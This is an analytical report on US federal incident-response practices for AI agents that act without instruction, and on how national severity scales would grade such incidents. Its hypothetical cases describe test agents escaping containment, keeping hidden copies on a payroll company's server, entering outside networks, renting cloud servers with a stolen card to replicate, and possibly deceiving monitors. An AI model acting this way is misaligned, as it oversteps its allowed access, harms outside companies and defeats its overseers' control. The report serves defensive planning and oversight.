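Some of that help for developers already existed by then. NIST, the NSA and CISA had released their ten practices for AI agents on 16 October, about five weeks after the last of Anthropic's disclosures, while the workshop report took five and a half months. The practices are voluntary, which is probably one reason the agencies could publish them so quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing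 the closed environments in which companies test models.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise limits the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

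Suppose a developer gives an agent four days to write accounting software on a closed network. The developer erases the agent's files every night to test how well it copes with losing its work. On the second evening, the agent discovers that the gateway for downloading programming tools also lets it reach the rest of the internet. It saves its files on a payroll company's poorly protected server and fetches them the next morning.

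No rule prohibited the agent from storing files elsewhere. But the nightly erasure serves no purpose if the agent can keep a copy, so the agent has broken an implicit limit. Without the word "implicit", the developer could argue that no incident had occurred because the rule was unwritten. The event still counts as an incident despite the developer's mistake with the gateway, because the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness or misconfiguration "introduced by human error". That description also fits the summer's test incidents.

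A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an engineer had noticed the gateway's fault on the first day, before the agent used it, that would have been a near miss. If an agent tries a forbidden address and is blocked, that would probably be one too. The agencies want companies to learn from near misses because they reveal the same weak controls as real incidents without harming anyone.

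The definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's instructions, whether through prompt injection or because the model is *backdoored*, meaning that somebody secretly trained it to misbehave when it receives a particular signal. The exclusion makes sense because the two problems need different repairs. Responders to a prompt injection look for the attacker and block the hidden text, but a control incident has no attacker, so they have to tighten the limits on the agent.

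Under the agencies' definition, an attacker's instruction cannot be the "primary cause" of a control incident, but it can contribute to one. Suppose an attacker's hidden text tells an agent to send out a customer list, and the agent also switches off the company's logging because the logs slow it down, which the attacker did not ask for. The company would have a cyberattack and, arguably, a control incident, and it would need the repairs for both.

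An event can be both a control incident, in which the AI system causes the problem, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters the payroll company's server without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large unauthorised payment from an account it was allowed to use | Yes | Only if it broke a law or a policy on security or acceptable use |
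| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send out customer files | No | Yes |
| Criminals direct an agent to break into a bank | No | Yes |

The payment shows that the boundary is less clear than the agencies suggest. SP 800-61 also defines a violation of law, security policy or "acceptable use policies" as a cybersecurity incident. A company whose policies cover its agents could therefore count most control incidents as cybersecurity incidents too. That might help, because its existing cyber team would then have to respond.

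In its announcement four days later, NSA (2026) used a looser definition, covering agents that take significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Read literally, this excludes an agent that broke out of one closed test machine into another, which the joint definition covers, because the breakout would have no effect on the real world. It also includes an agent under an attacker's control, which the joint definition leaves out, because that agent acts outside its user's intent. The joint document is the better guide, but a company that read only the announcement could count its incidents differently from one that read the guidance.

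### Who should follow the ten practices

The practices follow the usual stages of an incident plan.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check the monitors and protect them from interference. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the harm and shut down unwanted activity. |
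| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the focus is especially on models before release and models with reduced safeguards. This focus is sensible because testing how well a model can hack requires letting it try. The agencies say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The NSA goes further and "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them, although a company that only pays to use another company's agent has little use for advice on stopping it from copying its own model weights.

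The technical controls mostly limit agents to the access they need, run them on machines that the company discards after one use, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. The guidance also advises companies to be able to block or stop an agent quickly, and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any weakness.

The organisational advice matters more for the question of who activates a response. Each company sets its own indicators, criteria and severity scoring, because a common severity score has yet to be developed. The developer in the accounting case therefore decides whether the agent's access to the payroll server was "significant", and a competitor could reasonably set a different threshold. The guidance also advises the company to write a control policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and to use software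 to enforce it automatically. That would allow a response overnight while staff are asleep, but only to scenarios the company had anticipated.

The agencies also recommend drills, a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily for this work on a few little-known non-profits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intruder through a network but may know less about why a model tried to break out of its environment, so a developer would probably want both kinds of auditor.

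### Noticing the agent

The later practices work only if someone notices the agent. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but it comes from people who know the test environments, and it suggests that the disclosed cases are a poor guide to the total number of escapes.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against depending on AI alone and want both people and AI systems to test the controls before use. They say companies should use AI for this testing only where an agent that strays from its task could not harm critical systems.

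Checking the monitors would help in the accounting case. The developer's monitor might cover everything the agent writes on its own machine but not the gateway's traffic, because everyone thought the gateway led only to programming tools. An engineer could discover this in an afternoon by sending a harmless file through the gateway to an outside address and seeing whether an alarm goes off.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

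If the alarm goes off at 2 a.m. on the fourth day, the developer can hardly leave the agent connected to a stranger's server while copying the logs, even though the agencies list preserving evidence before shutdown. The developer could immediately cut the agent's network connection, freeze the machine, and copy its memory before switching it off. This stops the harm in seconds and loses very little evidence. As with any of the quick mechanisms the agencies recommend, it works only if the developer has built and practised the freeze beforehand.

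Two of the practices can conflict, because discarding each machine after one use makes it harder for an agent to leave anything behind but also destroys the evidence on the machine. The company therefore has to send its logs somewhere the agent can't reach and keep them after the machine is gone. Even complete logs may show only what the agent did. Working out why is harder, as Japan AISI points out, and the answer affects whether the company should worry about one faulty gateway or about the model.

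Some of the evidence is on the payroll company's server. The developer may know the address and even the password, but an engineer who logged in to delete the agent's files would be making another unauthorised entry, and might destroy the payroll company's only record of what happened. The developer needs the payroll company's cooperation, so it should call the company in the first hour of the response, although coordination with affected parties is eighth on the list.

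The developer also has to decide how much to shut down. If 59 other agents use the same gateway, any of them could have found the same hole. Stopping all 60 wastes several days of work if only one misbehaved, but leaving the others running risks 59 more break-ins. The developer could instead close the gateway and let the agents carry on without it, though they would lose some tools for a few hours. According to Johnson, the agencies encourage companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or a test offline. With such a policy, a developer could make this choice before it has an expensive test to protect.

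Japan's institute proposes judging AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them. In this case, a company that could see which agents had used the hole and isolate them would not have to close the gateway to everyone.

### When an agent may run again

Before agents resume work, the company should verify and strengthen containment. Repeating the test to see whether the agent behaves gives only weak evidence, because an agent can act differently each time. If the agent looks for outside storage in one run out of 50, there is about a two in three chance that 20 repeats would all be clean, even if the company had fixed nothing. The company would need about 150 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

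Testing the gateway is quicker, because an engineer can try each kind of connection and see whether the gateway refuses it. The agencies therefore have good reason to make the restart depend on containment rather than on a belief that the agent has improved. But an agent that found one unexpected route may still find another.

According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being briefed on the risks. Executives can accept a delay that a test engineer can't. They also know what the delay costs, so the quality of the decision depends a lot on who briefs them and whether that person can safely recommend waiting.

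OpenAI had proposed something stricter for its own field on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI companies will find it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

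Under the federal practice, the accounting agent's developer checks the agent's containment because something went wrong. OpenAI's proposal would require the documents even if nothing had, so somebody might have had to show beforehand that the gateway led only where it should. Neither approach gives an outsider the power to block a restart. An independent auditor could advise against it, but the company could overrule the auditor.

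### Telling victims, the government and the public

The first reporting practice is to notify the people affected, which the California, New York and EU reporting rules don't require developers to do. The agencies also want developers to accept reports from outsiders. If the payroll company's technician found the strange files before the developer's alarm went off, the technician would need an address to write to and someone there who took the report seriously. A report sent through a general customer-service form is unlikely to reach the engineer running the test.

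Reporting to the government is voluntary, and state laws probably wouldn't require it in this case. But if several companies reported trouble with the same gateway product, CISA could warn everyone who used it. For this purpose, near misses are almost as informative as incidents, and companies may find them less embarrassing to report.

Publication helps researchers, customers and developers that the government is not in contact with. But a detailed account published on the first day would reveal to criminals that the payroll company's server was open. The developer could publish the fault in the gateway early, so that others can check their own gateways, and leave out the victim's details until the server is secure. It should also agree on the wording with the payroll company, which may have to explain the incident to its own clients.

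### Are the victims left exposed?

The sharpest public criticism of the guidance concerns the companies affected by an agent's actions. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article in TechRadar, Parnes (2026) writes that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote for developers, and the payroll company can't make a developer follow a voluntary document. If the developer decided not to call, the payroll company might never learn that the agent had been there.

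Few potential victims are ready to handle such an incident by themselves. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, observes that many organisations have well-tested plans for cyber incidents such as ransomware, but that not many have updated them for AI (Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*). In a readiness checklist, the security training organisation SANS asks whether an organisation's plan covers whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers if a supplier's internal test breaks into its systems. SANS also asks what the organisation would do if its AI provider refused to handle the evidence in the middle of an incident. A victim that relied on a hosted model to examine hostile code could lose its main tool while it was still responding to the attack.

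The agencies could fairly reply that a manual for developers doesn't have to repeat guidance that victims already have. SP 800-61 is for every organisation's response team, and the payroll company would secure its server in much the same way no matter who or what had broken in. CISA has also told organisations how to contain intrusions by AI agents faster (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

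The reply is right about securing the server, but the victim of a control incident can also get help from the agent's developer, which a crime victim can't expect from the criminal. The developer can say exactly when the agent arrived, what it copied, which passwords it used and whether it is still active, and can delete the copied data. The payroll company would get the most from the developer if it knew what to ask for on the first call, so the guidance would be more useful with a one-page list of requests for victims to make. A contract could require a developer to meet those requests, but only for its customers, and the company the agent chose had no connection to the developer.

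If the payroll company sued, its lawyers could cite the guidance's ten practices as evidence of what a careful developer does, even though no law requires them. That would give developers a reason to follow the guidance, but a lawsuit would come too late to protect the salary records.

### If the developer can't stop its agent

The practices work only if the company can reach the machines its agent runs on. Suppose the accounting agent, besides storing its files elsewhere, has used a stolen card to rent servers from three cloud companies and started copies of itself on them. The developer shuts down everything in its own building, but the copies keep running. One cloud company disconnects its server after a phone call, another wants a court order, and the third is abroad and doesn't answer.

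The developer can notify the government, but the ten practices are steps for companies, so officials would have to work from older plans. The closest is the draft cyber plan that CISA (2024) released for comment. Under it, CISA could help anyone whose systems the copies had entered, the FBI could investigate, and the agencies could form a coordination group if the incident was serious enough. The draft doesn't make any agency responsible for getting every copy switched off, and it creates no power to order a cloud company to do so. The federal annexes for disease outbreaks and chemical releases have no such step either. A classified plan might include one, but cloud companies couldn't prepare for a request they didn't know to expect.

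The October guidance makes AI acting without instruction part of official planning, but only for the stage when a company can still handle it. Researchers have proposed steps for the stage after that, including graded shutdowns. California's proposed power to order an immediate shutdown would be a start, but it would be much less useful once copies of the AI were running on computers outside the state's reach.

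NIST's planned work may not close the gap. NIST wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but its announcement does not list the agencies that would have to act if all three failed. The industry presentation at NIST's workshop advised governments to build on institutions that are already good at incident response. In the United States, that suggests CISA and the FBI, which have staff on call and contacts at the large cloud companies.

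Those two agencies could write a short companion to the guidance that covers what to do once the company's notice arrives. It would specify which duty officer takes the call, what facts to ask for, and who contacts each cloud company. It could also include a draft request that government lawyers had approved in advance, based on whichever existing law they thought strongest. The cloud companies could then explain, months before an emergency, what evidence they would need to disconnect a customer outside business hours.

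## How severity is graded, from the 2016 cyber scale to the missing AI score

A duty officer who takes a developer's call at night has to decide how serious the incident is before doing much else. A severity scale gives officials a common set of graded levels for making that decision. The level determines who gets woken, which powers officials can use and whether a plan comes into force. Under the US draft cyber plan, the response steps begin at level 2. From level 3, the agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that coordinates their work.

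Of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), 35 have a national scale for cyber incidents or plan one, according to OSCE's *National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), a handbook for governments. France matches its levels to the American ones, so French officials can tell their American counterparts how bad an incident is with a single number. The French scale also covers whether an incident could count as an armed attack under the UN Charter, which it treats as "probably possible" only at the top two levels. A wrong grade could therefore affect that legal judgment as well as staffing.

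To compare the scales, suppose a developer is testing how well a new AI agent can find security flaws. At 10 p.m. the agent leaves its test network through a badly configured connection and enters the office networks of a courier, an insurance broker and a furniture maker, each with about 40 employees. It looks around but doesn't copy or change anything. At 4 a.m. an engineer notices and stops the agent by cutting its connection. Nobody told the agent to leave the test, so this is a control incident under US guidance.

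### The US levels from white to black

Officials use the 2016 US Cyber Incident Severity Schema to rate the danger a cyber incident poses to national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties, and public health and safety. At level 3 and below, they also consider public confidence.

| Level | Name and colour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency, black | Imminent threat to infrastructure services over a wide area, to the stability of the national government or to American lives |
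| 4 | Severe, red | *Likely* to have a *significant* impact on these interests |
| 3 | High, orange | *Likely* to have a *demonstrable* impact on them |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | *May* have an impact on them |
| 1 | Low, green | *Unlikely* to have an impact on them |
| 0 | Baseline, white | *Highly unlikely* to have an impact, or unsubstantiated or trivial |

Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an incident at level 3 or above is a significant cyber incident. The guidelines also split the baseline level into blue for minor incidents and white for negligible ones.

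None of these conditions requires harm to have happened already, so officials could give an AI agent a high rating if they had evidence of what it was likely to do next. The three-companies case is probably level 1, because the agent has stopped and did no damage. But an official who thought that news of an escaped agent might shake public confidence could justify level 2, and the draft plan would then apply.

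CISA describes the schema as a qualitative baseline for discussion, and says many of the agencies responsible for particular sectors have written their own versions since 2016. A version for AI could keep the same levels and add examples, such as the level for an agent that has copied itself to one outside computer and the level for one that has copied itself to a thousand.

The schema's consequences are most definite when the victim is a civilian federal agency. The agency must notify CISA within an hour of its security team identifying an incident, and CISA replies with a risk rating within another hour. If CISA finds that the incident meets the conditions for orange, it suggests that the agency designate it a "major incident". If the agency does so, it must tell Congress within seven days. Every major incident also counts as a significant cyber incident. The courier, the broker and the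 furniture maker have no such duty to notify CISA under these rules, so they might never receive a rating.

### Calculating a score

CISA also has a numerical method, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS), for deciding which incidents should get its attention first. Analysts answer a question in each of eight categories. Each answer is worth a number of points, and each category has a weight. The result is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

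score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Here *s* is the number of points for an answer and *w* is the weight of its category. The public can try the method in US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but its settings are "notional" and differ from the ones the government uses. So the weights and points below are also invented, and they give a score for the courier, one of the three companies.

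| Category | What analysts judge | Weight | Points for the courier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Disruption to the victim's services | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed activity | What the intruder has done so far | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Location of activity | Part of the network, from its outer edge to safety systems | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| Actor characterisation | Type of attacker | 10 | 20 | 2 |
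| Information impact | Data lost, exposed or corrupted | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoverability | Time and help needed to recover | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors rely on the victim's sector | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim lost all service | 15 | 20 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **15** |

The courier scores 15 out of 100. It gets no points for functional impact, information impact or recoverability, because the agent disrupted nothing and took nothing. Those three categories make up 45% of the score here, so an intrusion that does no damage can't score more than 55, however skilled the intruder.

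"Potential impact" measures how much losing the victim's services would harm the country, not what the agent might have done. Suppose the same agent had reached the control equipment of a large gas distributor, again without tampering with anything. With 80 points for location and 100 each for cross-sector dependency and potential impact, the score would rise to 40. The agent would be no more capable or harder to stop, but it would have entered a more important company.

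The attacker-type category also fits the case badly. Analysts who suspected a foreign state might score it at 100 points instead of 20, which would raise the courier's overall score from 15 to 23. If they later learned that the intruder was a test agent, the overall score would fall again, even though they might then be more worried about what the agent could do elsewhere.

Scoring the other two companies doesn't help much, because if each scores 15, the average is still 15. LIFARS's *Scoring System Cyber Incident* (2018) noted that the system did not account for several simultaneous compromises and that people would have to adjust for them. According to OSCE, US officials also consider whether incidents are connected when they assess a campaign. But an analyst has to notice the connection first, and three low scores give little reason to look for one.

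Missing answers can also make an early score too low, because the public demonstration counts any category left blank as zero. An analyst at 4.15 a.m. may not know whether the agent took any data, and would need to treat the score as a minimum until somebody found out.

### Britain's categories and China's levels

Britain numbers its scale in the opposite direction, with category 1 the worst and category 6 the mildest, so "a five" means a national emergency in the US but a moderate incident in Britain. Officials from the two countries would do better to use the names when they talk to each other. The British names, from most to least severe, are national cyber emergency, highly significant, significant, substantial, moderate and localised.

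The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the same categories to every victim, from ministries to individuals, and Wired-Gov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* reproduces its text. An attack is category 1 if it causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security, and also leads to deaths or to severe economic or social consequences. Read literally, this definition requires officials to wait for the consequences, whereas an imminent threat is enough for the top US level. The definition also refers to an attack, and nobody attacked the three companies.

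Category 5 includes attacks on small organisations, and category 6, the least severe, includes attacks on individuals. The three companies would probably be in category 5 if the NCSC treated the intrusion as an attack. The category affects which agencies contact the victim. The Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC* tells councils to expect central government, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC to be involved at category 2 or 3. For categories 4 to 6, the NCSC typically passes the details to the National Crime Agency, which assigns any criminal investigation to a regional unit or local police. A detective could take a statement from the courier but would need specialist help to judge whether the agent might escape again.

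The NCSC handled 429 incidents over 12 months, of which 204 were nationally significant and 18 highly significant, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*. The "nationally significant" label covers almost half the incidents, so it is too broad to use for urgently alerting a minister, while "highly significant" is more manageable at 18 cases a year.

Outside government, Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre also rates incidents from 1 to 5 by factors such as the number of people or organisations affected and the financial damage, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The public and insurers can use such a rating to see how costly an incident was. For the three companies, the rating would be very low or there would be none.

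China has separate grades for cyber incidents and for incidents at generative AI services. Its *Guidelines for Grading Cybersecurity Incidents* are unusually precise. In the December 2023 version, any one of several conditions was normally enough for the top level, "particularly major". They included:

- a complete outage of critical information infrastructure for more than 6 hours, or of its main functions for more than 24
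- disruption to water, energy, heating or travel for more than 10 million people
- a leak of more than 100 million people's personal information
- direct losses of more than 100 million yuan

Thresholds like these are easy to apply once the figures are known, and officials can defend the result to their superiors. But the thresholds measure the outage rather than the intrusion, so an agent could spend six weeks inside a power company without meeting any of the four conditions, then meet two of them in an afternoon.

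China's AI guidelines of September 2025 have four severity levels, with level 1 the most serious. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the grade depends on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of level 2. Level 3 is "significant" and level 4 is "general". The three-companies case would be level 4, assuming the guidelines cover a model that the developer has not yet released. The scale is specific to AI services, but its criteria are still based on consequences.

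### Scales proposed for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has proposed warning levels based on signs such as deception or an agent acquiring resources without permission, so an incident can be graded before anyone loses money. The three-companies case would be level 2, an isolated incident in real use, because the agent had left the controlled test. If the logs showed that the agent had also deceived its monitors, the case would meet a condition for level 3, two indicators in the same system.

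A Chinese framework from July 2025, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, grades the model before any incident. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on the model's development or release. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework also has thresholds for hacking, so the agent's night in three networks would be a reason to retest the model against them.

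Zhang and colleagues also describe a grading system from earlier versions of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A third version of the framework was out by September 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Such grades could help a regulator decide which systems need the strictest rules. They are less useful during an incident, because the system's grade would be the same as it was before the incident began.

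The US guidance of October 2026 comes closer to a scale for incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA say the severity of a control incident may depend on what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. Under that approach, a break-in could count as serious even if it did no damage. For now each developer scores its own incidents, and the agencies list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

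The missing score also makes the guidance harder to apply, because the agencies say some of their ten practices may apply only at certain levels of severity. Without common levels, developers may disagree about which practices apply, and CISA would struggle to compare their reports.

### The same six hours on every scale

| Scale | From mildest to worst | Grade for the case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
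| US severity schema | 0 to 5 | 1, arguably 2 | Little danger to national interests, except perhaps public confidence |
| US scoring system, with invented settings | 0 to 100 | 15 per company | No disruption or data loss |
| French scale | 0 to 5 | 0 or 1 | Negligible or low impact |
| UK categories | 6 to 1 | 5, if it counts as an attack | Small victims |
| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre | 1 to 5 | 1 at most | Few victims and almost no cost |
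| Chinese cyber levels | 4 to 1 | 4 | No outage or leak |
| Chinese AI service levels | 4 to 1 | 4 | Minor services and almost no loss |
| IST warning levels | 0 to 5 | 2 | Isolated incident outside a controlled test |

The low grades are reasonable as a measure of how much help the victims need. Each company has to change its passwords, check its logs and close the gap the agent used. Sending a federal team to the furniture maker would take staff away from a victim with a worse problem.

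But the developer and the government also need to know how dangerous the agent is, and the harm at these three companies is poor evidence of that. The agent may have stopped short of damage because it had no reason to cause any, or because the engineer happened to look at a screen at 4 a.m. If the task had been different or the engineer hadn't looked, an agent with the same abilities could have caused an incident with a much higher grade.

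A scale built around the agent could rate capability, autonomy and ease of stopping separately. The capability rating would depend on how well the three companies had protected their networks. It would be high if the agent got through strong defenses in six hours, but not if it only guessed default passwords. The autonomy rating would be high because nobody told the agent to enter the networks. The agent would be rated easy to stop because cutting one connection was enough and it had left no copies of itself. The six hours it took to notice the agent would be a separate concern about the developer's monitoring.

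Averaging these ratings would hide what responders most need to know. A less capable agent running on servers in nine countries may be more urgent than a highly capable one that an engineer can stop by cutting a cable. In the three-companies case, the separate ratings would suggest that nobody needs to shut down a data centre, but that the developer should keep the agent offline until its test network is secure. They would also be a reason to warn other developers that morning.

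A capability rating can't show by itself that an incident has begun. The developer also holds most of the evidence for the rating and might rate its own model too low if a high rating could delay a release. Outside evaluators could help with that, though probably not within the first few hours of an incident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear event scale, from 1 to 7, takes account of failed safety layers as well as harm to people and the environment. A near accident at a power plant can reach level 3 without releasing any radiation if no safety provisions remain. An AI scale could similarly raise the grade for each containment layer that failed before somebody stopped the agent. The three-companies case would then get a higher grade for the bad connection and the monitor that missed it, whatever the agent did afterwards. Failed layers would be easier to check than a forecast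 of what the agent might have done.

### False alarms and late starts

Setting the threshold too low can produce too many reports. The OSCE handbook warns that a flood of reports can overwhelm a classification system, leaving officials unable to grade incidents accurately. It gives the example of an imaginary country where infrastructure operators report eagerly because they hope for help, and the national response team may not be able to keep up. Officials who have answered thirty false alarms in a month may also take longer to respond to the next call, even if it is serious.

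Peterson (2026), who writes about the security of industrial control systems, worries about exaggerated public alarm. *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* proposes a score from 0 to 10 that specialists would agree on online within 12 hours of a report. Politicians and journalists could then quickly see whether an incident deserved their attention, as they do with earthquakes. Peterson deliberately did not design the score for the victim or for security specialists, who need more detail. The three companies would score close to 0, which would be fair to the public but would not help another developer using the same test software.

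If the threshold is too high, officials start responding late and may forget how to use the system. The OSCE warns that people lose commitment to a system when very few incidents meet its threshold. Operators stop seeing the point of reporting, and senior officials stop expecting anything useful from it. The OSCE handbook therefore advises governments to aim for a target number of graded incidents rather than as many as possible.

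The right threshold depends on the response it triggers. In a simple model, a step is worth taking if it costs less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the incident becomes serious. Suppose early action would prevent £10 million of damage. Waking a duty officer, at £500, is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 in 20,000, but shutting down a data centre, at £2 million, is worthwhile only if it is above 1 in 5.

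A single activation threshold can't suit both minor and drastic responses. Governments could set a low threshold for telephone calls, saving logs and warning other developers, and a much higher one for cutting off services. Even the low threshold needs some limit, because officials may stop taking calls seriously after too many false alarms. Every few months, they could compare the number of alarms with the number that turned out to matter, and adjust the threshold accordingly.

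The risk of responding late should count for more with AI agents than with most other incidents, because an agent may be easy to stop at 4 a.m. and very hard to stop by noon. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for investigating, but a much weaker reason for drastic action, since shutting down a hospital's systems by mistake could also kill people.

### Who may declare an AI emergency

The American, British, Chinese and EU plans have no separate national declaration for an AI emergency, so officials would have to use a power meant for another kind of emergency.

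In the United States, that could be the homeland security secretary's declaration of a significant incident or, if an agent's actions led to an outbreak or a disaster, a declaration by the health secretary or the president. The White House's Cyber Response Group decides the severity level separately.

The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* says that in Britain the NCSC and law enforcement, not the victim, assess an incident's category. This should keep companies from overstating an incident out of fear or playing it down out of embarrassment. In a category 1 emergency, ministers take the lead through COBR, the government's crisis committee.

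China's AI guidelines apply to both AI service providers and the departments responsible for incident response, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted Guide on Generated Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company's response team can grade an incident but can't declare a national emergency. The general plan of the CPC Central Committee and State Council covers the central leadership's response to "particularly major" emergencies, so the grade helps determine whether an incident reaches the top of government. In the EU, the technical and operational cyber networks each activate themselves, and the country holding the Council's presidency normally activates the political response.

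In the three-companies case, officials in any of these places would probably hear of the incident only from the developer, since the courier, the broker and the furniture maker have noticed nothing. The engineer who cut the connection would be the first to grade the incident, using whatever criteria the developer had written, and would decide at 4 a.m. whether to wake anyone else.
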